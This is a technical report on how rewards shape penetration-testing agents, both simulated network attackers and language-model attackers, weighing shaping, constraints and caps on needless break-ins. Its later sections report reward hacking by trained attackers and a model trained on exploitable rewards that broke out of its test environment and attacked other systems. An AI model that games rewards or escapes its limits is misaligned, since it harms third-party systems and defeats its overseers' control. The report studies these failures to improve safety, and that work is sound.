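A potential based on the number of hosts held does not change the best policy, but it gives poor guidance during training. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for basic Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates at the potential of each state instead of at zero. An agent shaped by host count therefore starts out rating every break-in as progress and must unlearn this for the needless ones. If training stops too early, some of that initial preference may remain.

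A better potential would use d, the number of break-ins the attacker still needs to reach its goal. On the four-host network, d starts at 3, so the designer could set the potential to 10 × (3 − d). The direct route then brings the same extra rewards as before. But capturing the second office computer leaves d unchanged, so the attacker loses 0.2 for that step instead of gaining 9.7.

This potential is also less vulnerable to the end-of-episode trap. If the designer forgets to set it to zero at the end of the episode, every attacker that reaches the target keeps the same potential of 30, regardless of how many hosts it took. After discounting, that is worth 29.1 on the direct route and 28.8 on the detour, so the error doesn't reward taking extra hosts. The error could still distort episodes that end before the attacker reaches its target.

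A simulator can calculate d during training even if the agent can't. The extra rewards cancel whether or not the agent can see the potential, so partial observability doesn't change which policy is best. But it can make learning harder, because a reward that depends on hidden facts looks partly random to the agent. The agent doesn't need the reward after training, so it can run on a network nobody has mapped.

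### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews the theory in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and finds only partial results on speed. In one of them, Laud and DeJong (2003) showed that when few decisions separate an action from the next informative reward, learning time depends on the size of the relevant part of the problem, not the whole problem. A potential based on d should help in this way because the attacker gets useful feedback after each necessary break-in.

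The theorem also covers only the best policy, which training may not find. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks trained defenders on the second CAGE challenge. Dividing every penalty by ten can't change which policy is best, but it worsened the trained defenders' average score over 100 steps against Meander, the exhaustive scripted attacker, from −17.0 to −43.7, measured on the original scale. Against B_line, the direct attacker, the score hardly changed. Multiplying every penalty by ten made little difference against either attacker.

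Adding a constant to the reward can cause similar trouble. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) added several constants to one defender's reward and at first found large effects on performance. They traced these effects to the standard version of PPO, which applies a single limit on update size to both the policy and the estimates of future reward. Large errors in the estimates used up most of that limit. After they separated the policy from the estimates and adjusted the settings, the differences were much smaller.

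That test used episodes of a fixed length, so adding a constant to each step's reward raised every policy's total by the same amount. In NASim, an episode ends when the attacker has captured all its targets, so a constant can change which policy is best. Adding 3 to every step would turn a penalty of 1 per action into a reward of 2. With a target worth 100 and γ = 0.99, the attacker would then earn the most by delaying its last capture until just before the step limit.

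Potential-based shaping can't repair a bad base reward. If the host values already make a detour worthwhile, it will still be worthwhile after shaping. The designer has to remove the value of ordinary hosts before adding the potential.

A designer can change the potential during training, for example as the agent's estimates improve, but has to apply the changes consistently. Deep Q-learning agents store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if a program updates the potential of a stored step's arrival state but not its departure state. Recalculating both with the same version of the potential avoids this error, though the agent then has to learn from rewards that keep changing.

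### Reward machines in penetration testing

Some researchers guide an agent with a reward machine, which works like a small flowchart. Events such as "found a password" move the agent from one stage to the next, and each move can carry a reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes how to calculate a potential for each stage automatically, and it sets the potential of every final stage to zero.

Successful and failed endings must have the same potential, so shaping can reward an agent for failing. In one example, an agent that should fetch coffee gets an extra reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, but the best policy is still to fetch the coffee. Likewise, in a simulated attack that ends when the attacker hits a honeypot, the ordinary reward would have to discourage that ending, because the shaping can't.

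*Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (Li, Dai and Yan, 2024) uses reward machines to train an attacker that already has a foothold in a network. The simpler machine repeats three subtasks: find login credentials, use them to connect to a new node, and gain higher privileges there. A more detailed version adds a subtask for discovering nodes. The agent learns a separate set of value estimates for each stage. It trained more efficiently than agents without reward machines, and performed better with the more detailed machine than with the simpler one.

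The rewards don't meet the conditions for potential-based shaping. The attacker earns a per-compromise reward of 1 point each time it gains higher privileges on a node, and 10 points when it reaches the final goal. It never has to give back the single points. Suppose the attacker is one step from the goal and could first take another node in three steps. At γ = 0.99, taking the node would add about 1 point, while the delay would reduce the value of the final reward by only 0.3.

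Li, Dai and Yan wanted the attacker to own as many nodes as possible. Their reward suits that purpose but would not suit a test with a single target. Their list of events includes the capture of a target node, but neither machine uses that event, so the attacker earns no more for capturing a target than for capturing any other node, unless doing so completes the goal.

A designer could adapt the same flowchart to a narrow attack by keeping the 10 points for the goal and replacing the single points with a potential for each stage. The agent would then have no net gain from repeating the cycle of obtaining credentials, connecting and raising its privileges, because each full cycle would return it to the same potential.

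Other attackers described earlier also keep their progress rewards, including those that Shaikh and colleagues trained and any NASim agent that earns points for discovering hosts. No published network attacker appears to have trained with potential-based shaping that meets all the conditions, so its effect on needless break-ins remains untested.

### What defenders learn from sparse and dense rewards

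The best-controlled comparisons of reward designs in this field come from studies of agents trained to defend networks. They compare sparse rewards, which an agent receives only in a few situations, with dense rewards, which it receives on most steps. These experiments test the common belief that more frequent feedback produces better agents, but not the shaping theorem, because none of the dense rewards is potential-based.

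In the 2023 study, the defender received an extra 0.1 or 1 point for every step on which it incurred no penalty. Neither bonus significantly improved the defender's final score, and a curiosity bonus didn't help either.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) used a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, in *Less is more?*. They arranged between 2 and 50 hosts in a line, and the attacker entered at one end. It attacked on 90% of its turns, always successfully, and did nothing on the rest. The defender could scan the network or restore a host, and in some tests could also place a decoy. For each setting, they trained 25 defenders and tested each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

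The 2026 study added more reward designs, random turn orders and MiniCAGE, the fast version of the second CAGE challenge, with B_line as the attacker. To compare defenders trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues used a "ground-truth score", which doesn't depend on the reward. Simulators usually calculate the reward at the end of a step, so the reward doesn't count a host that the attacker captures and the defender restores within the same step. The ground-truth score is the larger of two counts of compromised hosts, one taken partway through the step and one at the end. *Less is more?* describes the score as a penalty of 1 for any step with a compromise, but its published figures match the count of compromised hosts.

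| Defender's reward per step | Average score, Yawning Titan | Average score, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 per compromised host | 6.29 | Not tested |
| Standard detailed reward, with action penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 |

Lower scores are better. In Yawning Titan the worst outcome is losing every host, and in MiniCAGE it is disruption of the operational server. The MiniCAGE defender can't remove the attacker from its starting host, so "clean" there means the attacker hasn't got beyond it. The Yawning Titan figures are for PPO defenders that could place decoys, averaged over all network sizes and turn orders.

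The defenders rewarded for a clean network did much better in Yawning Titan but only slightly better in MiniCAGE. The penalty for the worst outcome worked badly even though it was also sparse. As a defender improves, it gets less feedback because the worst outcome becomes rarer.

The MiniCAGE result also depends on which harm is measured. Defenders rewarded for a clean network confined the attacker mostly to user hosts. Over 100 steps, the attacker's privileged-access count on enterprise hosts averaged 1.3, compared with 21.8 against defenders trained on the standard reward. But the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. The ground-truth score weights every host equally, so it doesn't reflect how much worse it is to lose that server.

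Defenders trained on the standard reward restored hosts about 86 times per episode, compared with 66 for those rewarded for a clean network, even though only the standard reward penalises restoring a host. Bates and colleagues suggest that the penalty biased the defenders towards restoring valuable servers, which left the attacker on the user hosts it needed to reach those servers again.

### Would the same hold for attackers?

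The advantage of sparse rewards may not carry over to attackers. A defender usually starts with a clean network and can earn its reward from the first step, while an attacker starts far from its target and may need a great many random actions to reach it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards work well for defenders partly because they start in or near the goal state.

One setting in *Less is more?* is closer to the attacker's problem. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, the network was clean at the end of a step only if the attacker happened to do nothing. The defender therefore rarely received the sparse reward, and the dense reward worked better on the larger networks.

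| Hosts in the network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with +1 for a clean network | 0.90 | 1.06 | 3.91 | 6.98 | 12.68 |
| Score with −1 per compromised host | 1.22 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 2.88 | 8.30 |

An attacker rewarded only for a distant target should have at least as much trouble, but it doesn't necessarily need a reward for every host. Simon and colleagues got good results by choosing better training networks instead, and a potential based on d could provide early feedback.

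The risk of bias from dense rewards should carry over more directly, because it depends on which policies earn the most reward. An attacker that gains points for each host has to weigh those points against a faster route to its target, just as a defender that loses a point for restoring a host has to weigh that loss against the loss of a server. If the designer chose the point values arbitrarily, these trade-offs are arbitrary too.

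The evaluation method should also carry over to attackers, where the surplus can serve as the measure that doesn't depend on the reward. An evaluator would need to record each host when the attacker first captures it, because a defender may restore the host before the step ends.

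## Can a limit on needless break-ins be written into the training objective?

A designer can discourage needless break-ins directly in the training objective, instead of relying on action costs or detection penalties. A simulator can count the hosts an attacker breaks into needlessly during training, but no known study has trained an attacker to keep that count low. The closest studies are one that rewarded depth and breadth separately and one that tried to limit an attacker's costs.

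### A penalty for each surplus host

The simplest method subtracts a fixed weight w for each surplus host:

adjusted return = return − w × surplus

In the earlier comparison of action costs, a two-host route to a target worth 100 cost 20 on average, and a four-host route cost less, 13.3, because its exploits failed less often.

| Weight w | Two-host route | Four-host route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
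| 0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | Four hosts |
| 2 | 80.0 | 82.7 | Four hosts |
| 5 | 80.0 | 76.7 | Two hosts |

The four-host route saves 6.7 points but has two surplus hosts, so a weight above about 3.3 per surplus host reverses the agent's choice. If each attempt deducted 6 points instead of 3, the weight would have to exceed 6.7, so a designer who changes the deductions for actions has to set the weight again. *SoK* warns that two rewards with the same verbal description can produce very different behaviour if their relative sizes differ. It found that 10 of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security left the reward function unclear.

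The simulator could subtract a penalty w for each break-in that leaves the number of hosts still needed unchanged. It could also subtract w for every break-in, which is a per-compromise reward with the sign reversed. Without discounting, both versions rank the attackers that reach the goal in the same order, because each attacker loses the same extra amount under the second version for the hosts it had to take. But penalizing every break-in can make the whole attack unattractive. If w is more than 40 points, even the two-host route loses points overall.

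In NASim, a designer could apply the cruder version by lowering every host's value by w. But NASim seems to apply positive values only at root access. If it treats negative values the same way, an attacker that stops at user access would avoid the penalty.

A penalty of w points per needless break-in can't shorten a blind search, but it can make scanning first more worthwhile. The earlier nine-host search averaged four needless break-ins and a return of 85, so the attacker should keep searching in the same way until w reaches about 21, when the best policy is not to start. With a deduction of 2 points per scan, scanning first lowered the return by 1 point compared with breaking in blindly but avoided three needless break-ins on average, so it is the better choice whenever w is above a third of a point.

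### Several objectives at once

The designer has to settle the trade-off before training when using a single weight. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective and looks for a range of policies to choose from later. The policies worth keeping form the Pareto front, where improving one objective means doing worse on another. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), which studies defenders, notes that the best policy on the front depends on the user's priorities.

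The usual way to find these policies is to train agents on many weighted sums of the rewards, but this can miss part of the front. Suppose the attacker also has a three-host route with an average cost of 17.5. It belongs on the front because it has fewer hosts than the four-host route and a lower average cost than the two-host route. But no weight makes it the best route, because the four-host route is best at weights below 3.3 and the two-host route is best at weights above 3.3.

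The Chebyshev method can find it. This method compares each policy with an ideal point, which combines the best value for each objective, and scores the policy by its largest weighted shortfall:

score = max over objectives of (weight × distance from the ideal)

The ideal here is two hosts at a cost of 13.3, and lower scores are better. With a weight of 4 on hosts and 1 on cost, the two-host route scores 6.7, the three-host route 4.2 and the four-host route 8, so the three-host route ranks first.

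### Depth against breadth in a CAGE network

Yang and Liu used this method to produce varied attackers for defenders to train against. They modified the task from the first CAGE challenge to give the attacker two rewards. One was the value of the target hosts it compromised, minus a small action cost. The other was the value of each host where it gained privileged access. They measured depth by the number of actions the attacker needed to compromise the target, and breadth by the number of hosts where it gained privileged access.

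Yang and Liu drew the weights for the two rewards uniformly from 0 to 1 and kept the policies that performed best. They trained some agents on a weighted sum of the rewards. For the others, they changed the critic, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, to use the Chebyshev score. They set the ideal value for each objective to the best result so far plus a small margin. As a set, the Chebyshev agents offered better trade-offs than the weighted-sum agents.

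The agents in each group shared a network and a learning method but had different reward weights, and they ended up with different combinations of speed and access. This is direct evidence that the weighting moves attackers between depth and breadth. When two agents are on the same Pareto front, the one with more access must have taken longer to reach the target, because otherwise it would have outperformed the other agent.

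Yang and Liu give these results only as a plot, with no table of hosts taken at each weight, so a designer can't work out from the study how large the access reward has to be before an attacker leaves its route. They also kept only the best policies, which leaves out the agents that did badly on both objectives. They report no repeated runs at the same weights to show how much the agents varied by chance.

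For the weighted-sum agents, only the ratio of the two weights affects the best policy, since doubling both changes nothing. That ratio works like the value of an ordinary host, so varying the weights is the closest substitute for the missing experiment on host values. The tests did not include negative weights on access, which would have turned the second reward into a penalty for spreading.

Two other parts of the agent, which Yang and Liu call CLAP, may have encouraged spread at every weight. One is a curiosity bonus from random network distillation. The other is a coverage mask, which counts how often the agent has chosen each action during the episode. The agent learns how strongly these counts should change its current preferences, and an extra training penalty,

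Σ min(aᵢ, cᵢ)

discourages it from returning to actions it has already used. Here aᵢ is the current preference for action i and cᵢ is its count. The mask imitates a human tester who concentrates on newly discovered parts of a network. That saves wasted actions, but it also directs the attacker towards hosts it hasn't touched, and the test of depth and breadth had no version without it.

A Chebyshev score is a distance, so lower is better, but the published update rule puts it where PPO uses a value for which higher is better. The code presumably reverses the sign somewhere, though the paper doesn't describe this.

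CLAP's other tests measured efficiency. In tests on NASim networks of 8, 16 and 23 hosts, every method learned the smallest network, but a plain deep Q-network failed on the 16-host one. CLAP was more stable on the larger networks, though some of the Q-learning methods learned faster. AlphaGalileo's *Revolutionizing Cybersecurity with Coverage-Based Reinforcement Learning in Automated Penetration Testing*, a press release for the 2025 journal version, reports tests on networks of up to 500 hosts.

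### A cap on the average surplus

A designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable number of needless break-ins than a price for each one. A constrained Markov decision process takes such a limit, b, as part of the problem:

maximise E[return] subject to E[surplus] ≤ b

where E means the average over many episodes. The Lagrangian method turns this back into a penalty, but adjusts the weight, now written λ, during training. The agent maximises

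E[return] − λ(E[surplus] − b)

and after each batch of episodes the program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average surplus − b))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. The penalty for needless break-ins rises when the attacker exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below the limit.

In the earlier example of the two-host and four-host routes, with b = 0.1, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the agent begins on the four-host route, where its surplus of 2 raises λ by 0.19 per update. After 18 updates λ is 3.42, and the agent switches to the two-host route, where its surplus is 0. λ then falls by 0.01 per update until it drops below 3.33 and the agent switches back. If the agent always adapts immediately, it settles into a cycle of one update on the four-host route for every 19 on the two-host route. The average surplus is then 2/20 = 0.1, which is exactly the limit.

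The cycle matches a known result. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which applies constrained methods to a defender, notes that the best strategy under a single limit can be a random mixture of two fixed strategies. Here the attacker would take the four-host route 5% of the time, for an average return of 80.3. But a deep Q-network that always picks its best-rated action can't choose between routes at random. The saved agent will follow one route or the other, depending on when training stops. An agent that met the limit on average during training could therefore have a surplus of 2 in every later run.

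The Lagrangian method raises the penalty's weight only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so Yang, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* as a remedy applied after violations. Those violations harm nobody in a simulator, but each would be a real break-in on a live network.

### What a cap on the average permits

If an episode counts as one violation when the attacker takes any surplus host, a cap of 0.1 expected violations per episode permits a violation in one episode out of ten, indefinitely. If the cap applies to the number of surplus hosts instead, an attacker can meet it by taking one surplus host in every tenth episode or ten in every hundredth. Only a cap of zero rules out taking surplus hosts, because the number taken can't be negative, so no episode can offset the surplus from another.

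*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 90 episodes have no cost and ten have a cost of 100. The average is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes for trained agents on simulated robot tasks. On one navigation task, agents trained with a method called CPO had an average cost of 19 across all episodes but 139 across the worst tenth.

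Stricter limits did not fix this on the navigation tasks with many hazards, where the robots stopped making progress before their worst episodes came within the limit. But on some running tasks, several methods controlled the worst episodes without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this is possible when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

If the same is true of network attackers, a strict limit should be practical when the attacker knows its target and has a direct route, but it would be much harder to meet in a blind search. In the nine-host example, the attacker reaches the target last in one episode out of nine, after eight needless break-ins, and training cannot prevent that unless the attacker has better information.

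A designer can instead limit needless break-ins in every episode, rather than on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compared the two kinds of limit in a very small test problem. Damage varied widely between episodes under the average limit, but stayed at the permitted amount under the per-episode limit. For a network attacker, the simulator could show the agent how much of its allowance remains and block further needless break-ins once the allowance is used up. Tetteh and Fleming showed the agent its remaining allowance and penalised it for going over, but did not block any actions. This did not control the worst episodes on the navigation task.

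### The only known constrained attacker

Very little research applies constrained learning to network attackers. The only known example is *Multi-Objective Policy Optimization for Effective and Cost-Conscious Penetration Testing*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025). Only six of the 66 papers that *SoK* reviewed were about penetration testing. Constrained methods also appear in work on defence, including *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024).

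They trained a deep Q-network on three NASim networks. Each action had a cost of 1, and the attacker earned 100 for a successful penetration (a later passage gives 200). The agent kept separate estimates of future reward, Q_R, and future cost, Q_C, and chose the action with the highest value of

Q_R − λQ_C

The cost depends on the number of actions, so it doesn't directly discourage breaking into unneeded hosts, and this attacker would still have a reason to prefer the four-host route.

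After each episode, the method raises λ if the cost was higher than the average of past episodes and lowers it if the cost was lower, so it doesn't enforce a fixed limit. If an attacker used 500 actions in every episode, it would always match its own average and λ would never change.

The printed rule for learning Q_C is also a problem because it assumes that the agent will follow each action with the highest-cost continuation. When every action has a cost of 1, that means acting for as long as possible. Q_C would then be almost the same for every action except one that ends the episode, so the penalty would have little influence on the route. The code may handle this differently.

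Cai and colleagues report that, on the hardest network, their attacker took 88% less time than the best baseline and found 3,475 more distinct attack paths. They define the success rate as the number of distinct paths divided by the number of episodes, so an attacker that took the same perfect route 100 times would score 1%. The score therefore increases with variety, and a path through unnecessary hosts can raise it.

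### Deciding which hosts count

Whether a host is needless depends on what the attacker has already taken, so a fixed list of irrelevant hosts can't reliably define violations. In the four-host network from the introduction, the attacker needs one of the two office computers but not both. If the designer forbids both, the attacker can't reach the target. If the designer forbids only one, the choice is arbitrary, and the agent may learn to avoid that particular address.

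A simulator can calculate the number of needless break-ins on each network, though this gets harder as networks grow. The designer can avoid the calculation by penalizing every break-in, but not by capping the total. A cap of four hosts allows two needless break-ins on a network where the goal requires two hosts, and makes the goal unreachable on one where it requires six. To set a sensible cap, the designer has to know how many break-ins the goal requires, at least on average.

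Sometimes the attacker can reach the target only through a host that the designer wants it to avoid. In Huang and colleagues' study, the agent had to control at least one heavily defended host to reach its goal, and it still took one when they multiplied the penalties by 11. In that network, a higher penalty could only stop the agent from taking the hosts it could avoid.

Under a cap of zero, such an attacker can comply only by giving up the target. If the target is worth 100 points, the route loses 10, and stopping carries no penalty, the Lagrangian weight has to exceed 90 before giving up becomes the better choice. In a standard NASim scenario, where waiting out the step limit loses 1,000 points, the weight has to exceed 1,090. With one violation per episode and η = 0.1, that takes almost 11,000 updates, and until then the agent keeps learning to break the rule.

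*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to handle limits that may be impossible to meet: adjust them during training, weighing the reward against the constraint. This could suit a limit on needless break-ins, which the designer chose for efficiency or caution, but not a ban on attacking a host that the client has placed outside the test's scope. In that case, the agent should stop and a person should ask for permission.

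### Violations that rarely happen

The Lagrangian method can respond only to violations that occur in the sampled episodes. Suppose an attacker takes ten surplus hosts in 1% of episodes and none in the rest, and the limit is 0.05 surplus hosts per episode. Its true average is 0.1, twice the limit. But about 82% of 20-episode batches contain no violation, so λ falls after most updates and then jumps when a bad episode appears. Larger batches make the estimate of the average steadier but slow training.

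Testing has the same problem because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, an expected cost can only be estimated from a limited number of runs. An evaluator who ran this attacker 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no violations. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1% of episodes, the evaluator would need about 300 runs without a violation, on networks drawn from the same source as those the attacker will face.

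## What are language-model attackers rewarded for in training?

Most language-model attackers are rewarded for capturing a flag, a secret string stored where only a successful attacker can read it. Some also earn points for commands that run correctly, for reaching a new stage of the attack or for copying an expert. None of the published rewards described here penalizes breaking into a host the attacker didn't need. Much of the training has only a single target machine, so a needless break-in is impossible.

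### How a language model differs from a simulator agent

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about computer security, before anyone trains it to attack, whereas a NASim agent starts training with no knowledge of networks. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) gave a small model an ordinary account on a Linux machine and asked it to gain root access. Before any attack training, the model succeeded in 40.8% of runs within 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and the commands in it.

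Unlike a NASim agent, which picks from a fixed list of actions, a language model writes its commands as text, so a designer can't list them all in advance. One long command can also combine several simulated actions, which makes any penalty per command easy to get around.

A NASim agent's goal is defined only by its reward, but a language model is also given one in its prompt, which can specify the target and rule out other machines. The reward may not match the prompt. When Normann and colleagues replaced their detailed prompt with a minimal one, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the fully trained model's rate stayed between 88% and 92% with every prompt. Training made success depend less on the prompt's wording, but none of these tests varied an instruction about which machines to leave alone.

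### Scoring attempts against each other

Reinforcement learning comes last and adjusts what the model already does. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) recommends for its low computing needs. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the group:

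advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. Suppose three of four attempts capture the flag for 1 point and the fourth earns 0. The average is 0.75, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and the failed one −0.75. A successful attempt gets the same +0.25 whether it went through three hosts or eight. This objective-only reward has no action costs or discounting, so it doesn't favour the direct route, and the same is true of its simulator equivalent.

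### Rewards for the flag

The same gap exists when a model learns by copying successful attempts. Training on 486 recorded attempts that had captured the flag in CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 practice tasks, raised models' success rates by up to 11.6 percentage points. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that the flag was the only check, so nobody examined how each attempt reached it before using the attempt for training.

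Other tasks require a proof of success other than a flag. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on training its own models, cybersecurity makes up 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks. The model has to produce an input that triggers one particular bug in a program. Large programs can often crash in dozens of other ways, so the grader accepts only a crash of the right type in the right place. Any other crash receives no reward and no penalty.

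If a practice machine has only one flag, a weak model may fail every attempt in a group. All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing. Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *unix-ctf*, avoided this by hiding eight flags in each machine. The model earns 15 points for each flag and loses 1 for each turn or wrong answer. After 40 batches of training, an eight-billion-parameter model found 43.6% of the flags in a held-out test, up from 11.6%.

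This reward scheme is the closest match to NASim's host values and action costs. All eight flags are targets on one machine, so the scheme gives the model no incentive to skip any. If a designer used the same values on a network with one flag per host, the model would earn a net positive reward for every host it could take over in fewer than 15 turns, whether or not the client cared about that host. Bradway and colleagues chose the values without testing alternatives.

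### Rewards for speed

Normann and colleagues compared several reward designs. Their basic reward was +1 for root access and −1 for failure, minus 0.05 if the model made an invalid tool call. They then added a bonus for using few rounds, a bonus for using little computing time, or both, which the model could earn only if it succeeded. With a limit of 20 rounds, the round bonus was 0.75 for success in round 5 and 0.25 for success in round 15. The time bonus was at most 0.1.

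The table gives success rates on new practice machines, with 100 runs behind each figure.

| Reward | Within 5 rounds, best version | Within 20 rounds, best version | Within 20 rounds, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| Plus round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Plus time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Plus both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

With the round bonus, the model often tried familiar exploits in its first round, before it had any evidence that they would fit the target. Becker and colleagues' simulated attackers skipped scans for a similar reason. By the end of training, adding the round bonus had lowered success by eight points. A gap of that size could be partly chance with 100 runs, but it was the same with and without the time bonus.

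The version trained with the time bonus had a 93.3% success rate on a separate set of 12 scenarios, compared with 79.2% after imitation alone. A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in every run. Every scenario had one target machine, so these results show how a reward for speed affects scanning but not how it affects spread across a network.

### Rewards for copying an expert and for each correct command

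*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model in two stages. The first stage used more than 500 published walkthroughs, in which experts describe how they broke into practice machines. Kong and colleagues split these into about 14,000 steps, used another language model to write a plausible thought before each command, and checked the results by hand. At each step, the model being trained had to predict the next thought and the expert's next command.

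| What the model produced | Reward |
|---|---|
| Thought in the required format | +0.3 |
| Heading in the required format | +0.3 |
| Correct step number | +0.2 |
| Exactly the expert's command | +1.0 |
| A command that shares more than half its content with the expert's | 0.7 × the share |

In this stage, the model earns full marks for predicting the expert's route, even if that route includes a detour. A shorter route with different commands earns only the points for format and numbering.

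In the second stage, the model issued real commands for up to eight turns in InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. It earned 1.0 for the flag and 0.1 for each command that was valid and ran successfully. A failed command subtracted 0.1, and ending on a wrong flag subtracted 0.2.

These values reward extra commands, which an action cost would usually penalize. A model that captures the flag with its third command earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.2, while one that runs seven harmless commands first earns 1.7. If both attempts are in the same group, GRPO reinforces the slower one more. The study doesn't report how many commands the trained model ran. On one benchmark it used 31% fewer tokens (units of text) than the original model, which suggests that it didn't pad its attacks, but that count includes its reasoning as well as its commands.

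The next table converts the published percentages into tasks solved in at least one of three tries.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Walkthroughs, ordinary imitation | 1 | 3 |
| Walkthroughs, with the rewards above | 3 | 5 |
| Interactive tasks only | 3 | 4 |
| Both reward stages | 8 | 6 |

Training with both stages worked best, although on Cybench the full method solved only one more task than the walkthrough stage alone. On AutoPenBench, the full method came within one task of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the commercial models tested in 2025. Neither benchmark's score accounts for which hosts or files the model touched during the tasks.

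### Rewards for each new stage

In a 2026 project, two students trained a language model on a small network instead of a single machine. They set up four vulnerable servers and trained an attacker and a defender against each other with PPO. In each agent, a separate policy chose a host and a tool, and Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, wrote the command.

The attacker's main reward depended on the most advanced stage it had reached in the episode. When it reached a new stage, it received the difference between that stage's value and the value of the most advanced stage it had reached before.

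| Stage reached | Value | Episodes, untrained model | Episodes, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login details stolen | 0.5 | 5% | 71% |
| Commands run on a target | 1.5 | 5% | 21% |
| User flag captured | 3.5 | 2% | 21% |
| Root flag captured | 8.0 | 0% | 3% |

The attacker lost reward when the defender repaired a weakness. It also received a potential-based shaping reward, for which another language model judged how promising each state was. A final term rewarded well-formed commands and penalised repeated scans, exact repeats and commands that failed to parse or timed out. The students kept this term small, giving 0.025 for a valid command that ran cleanly, so 20 such commands earned as much as the first stage.

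In earlier versions, a larger bonus for valid commands led the attacker to cycle through harmless scans, and a separate one-time bonus for stealing login details led it to steal them and stop. The students removed the bonus for stealing login details, but that stage still earned 0.5 points, and most episodes in the final run got no further. A smaller model with two billion parameters found a similar shortcut, and its average reward rose steadily while it did little more than test connections. The larger model's average reward ended below that of its untrained version because it attempted difficult break-ins that often failed. Average reward was therefore a poor measure of progress for both models.

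Compromising a second host at the same stage added nothing to the reward, but the reward didn't discourage attacking extra hosts either. In one published episode, the attacker stole logins for all the servers from the database, captured a user flag on a second server, tried a third and then captured the root flag on a fourth. It needed neither the second server nor the third to reach the fourth. The two flags together brought about 7.5 points, the same as going straight to the root flag would have brought, apart from small per-step terms and discounting.

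Some of the spread may have come from the policy that chose the hosts. It chose a host again at every step and often switched targets, which interrupted attacks that needed several steps on one machine. This switching could make an attacker touch many hosts even if it weren't rewarded for doing so.

The results come from one training run, which produced six user flags on two hosts and one root flag. If the root flag accounts for the 3% in the table, the run had only about 30 to 40 episodes. All four servers were legitimate targets. A filter blocked destructive or out-of-scope commands before they ran, so the attacker couldn't learn from the consequences of leaving its scope. The project doesn't report whether a blocked command also reduced the reward.

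*Mastermind* (2026) also rewards intermediate progress, using graded milestones toward reproducing known software flaws. The milestones measure progress on one flaw, not the number of machines entered.

### What the laboratories disclose

The largest developers say much less about their rewards than academic groups do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to find unknown flaws, combine exploits and refuse fewer security requests. It completed 95.0% of the requests in an internal test of advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the general model it was built on. The announcement describes what the model was trained to do, but not how it was rewarded. In its material on the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning.

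During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with exploitable rewards. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to a greater degree than before this training. A reward can therefore make attacks on the wrong hosts more likely even if it assigns no value to any host.

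Anthropic also uses tasks that reward restraint. A designer makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, such as a missing permission. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Claude Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

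It later trained another version from the same halfway point with a wider set of such tasks. Simulated tests scored how badly each model argued its way around constraints, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). That version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The tests measured reasoning and not break-ins, but they are the best available evidence that rewarding a model for stopping changes how it treats a boundary.

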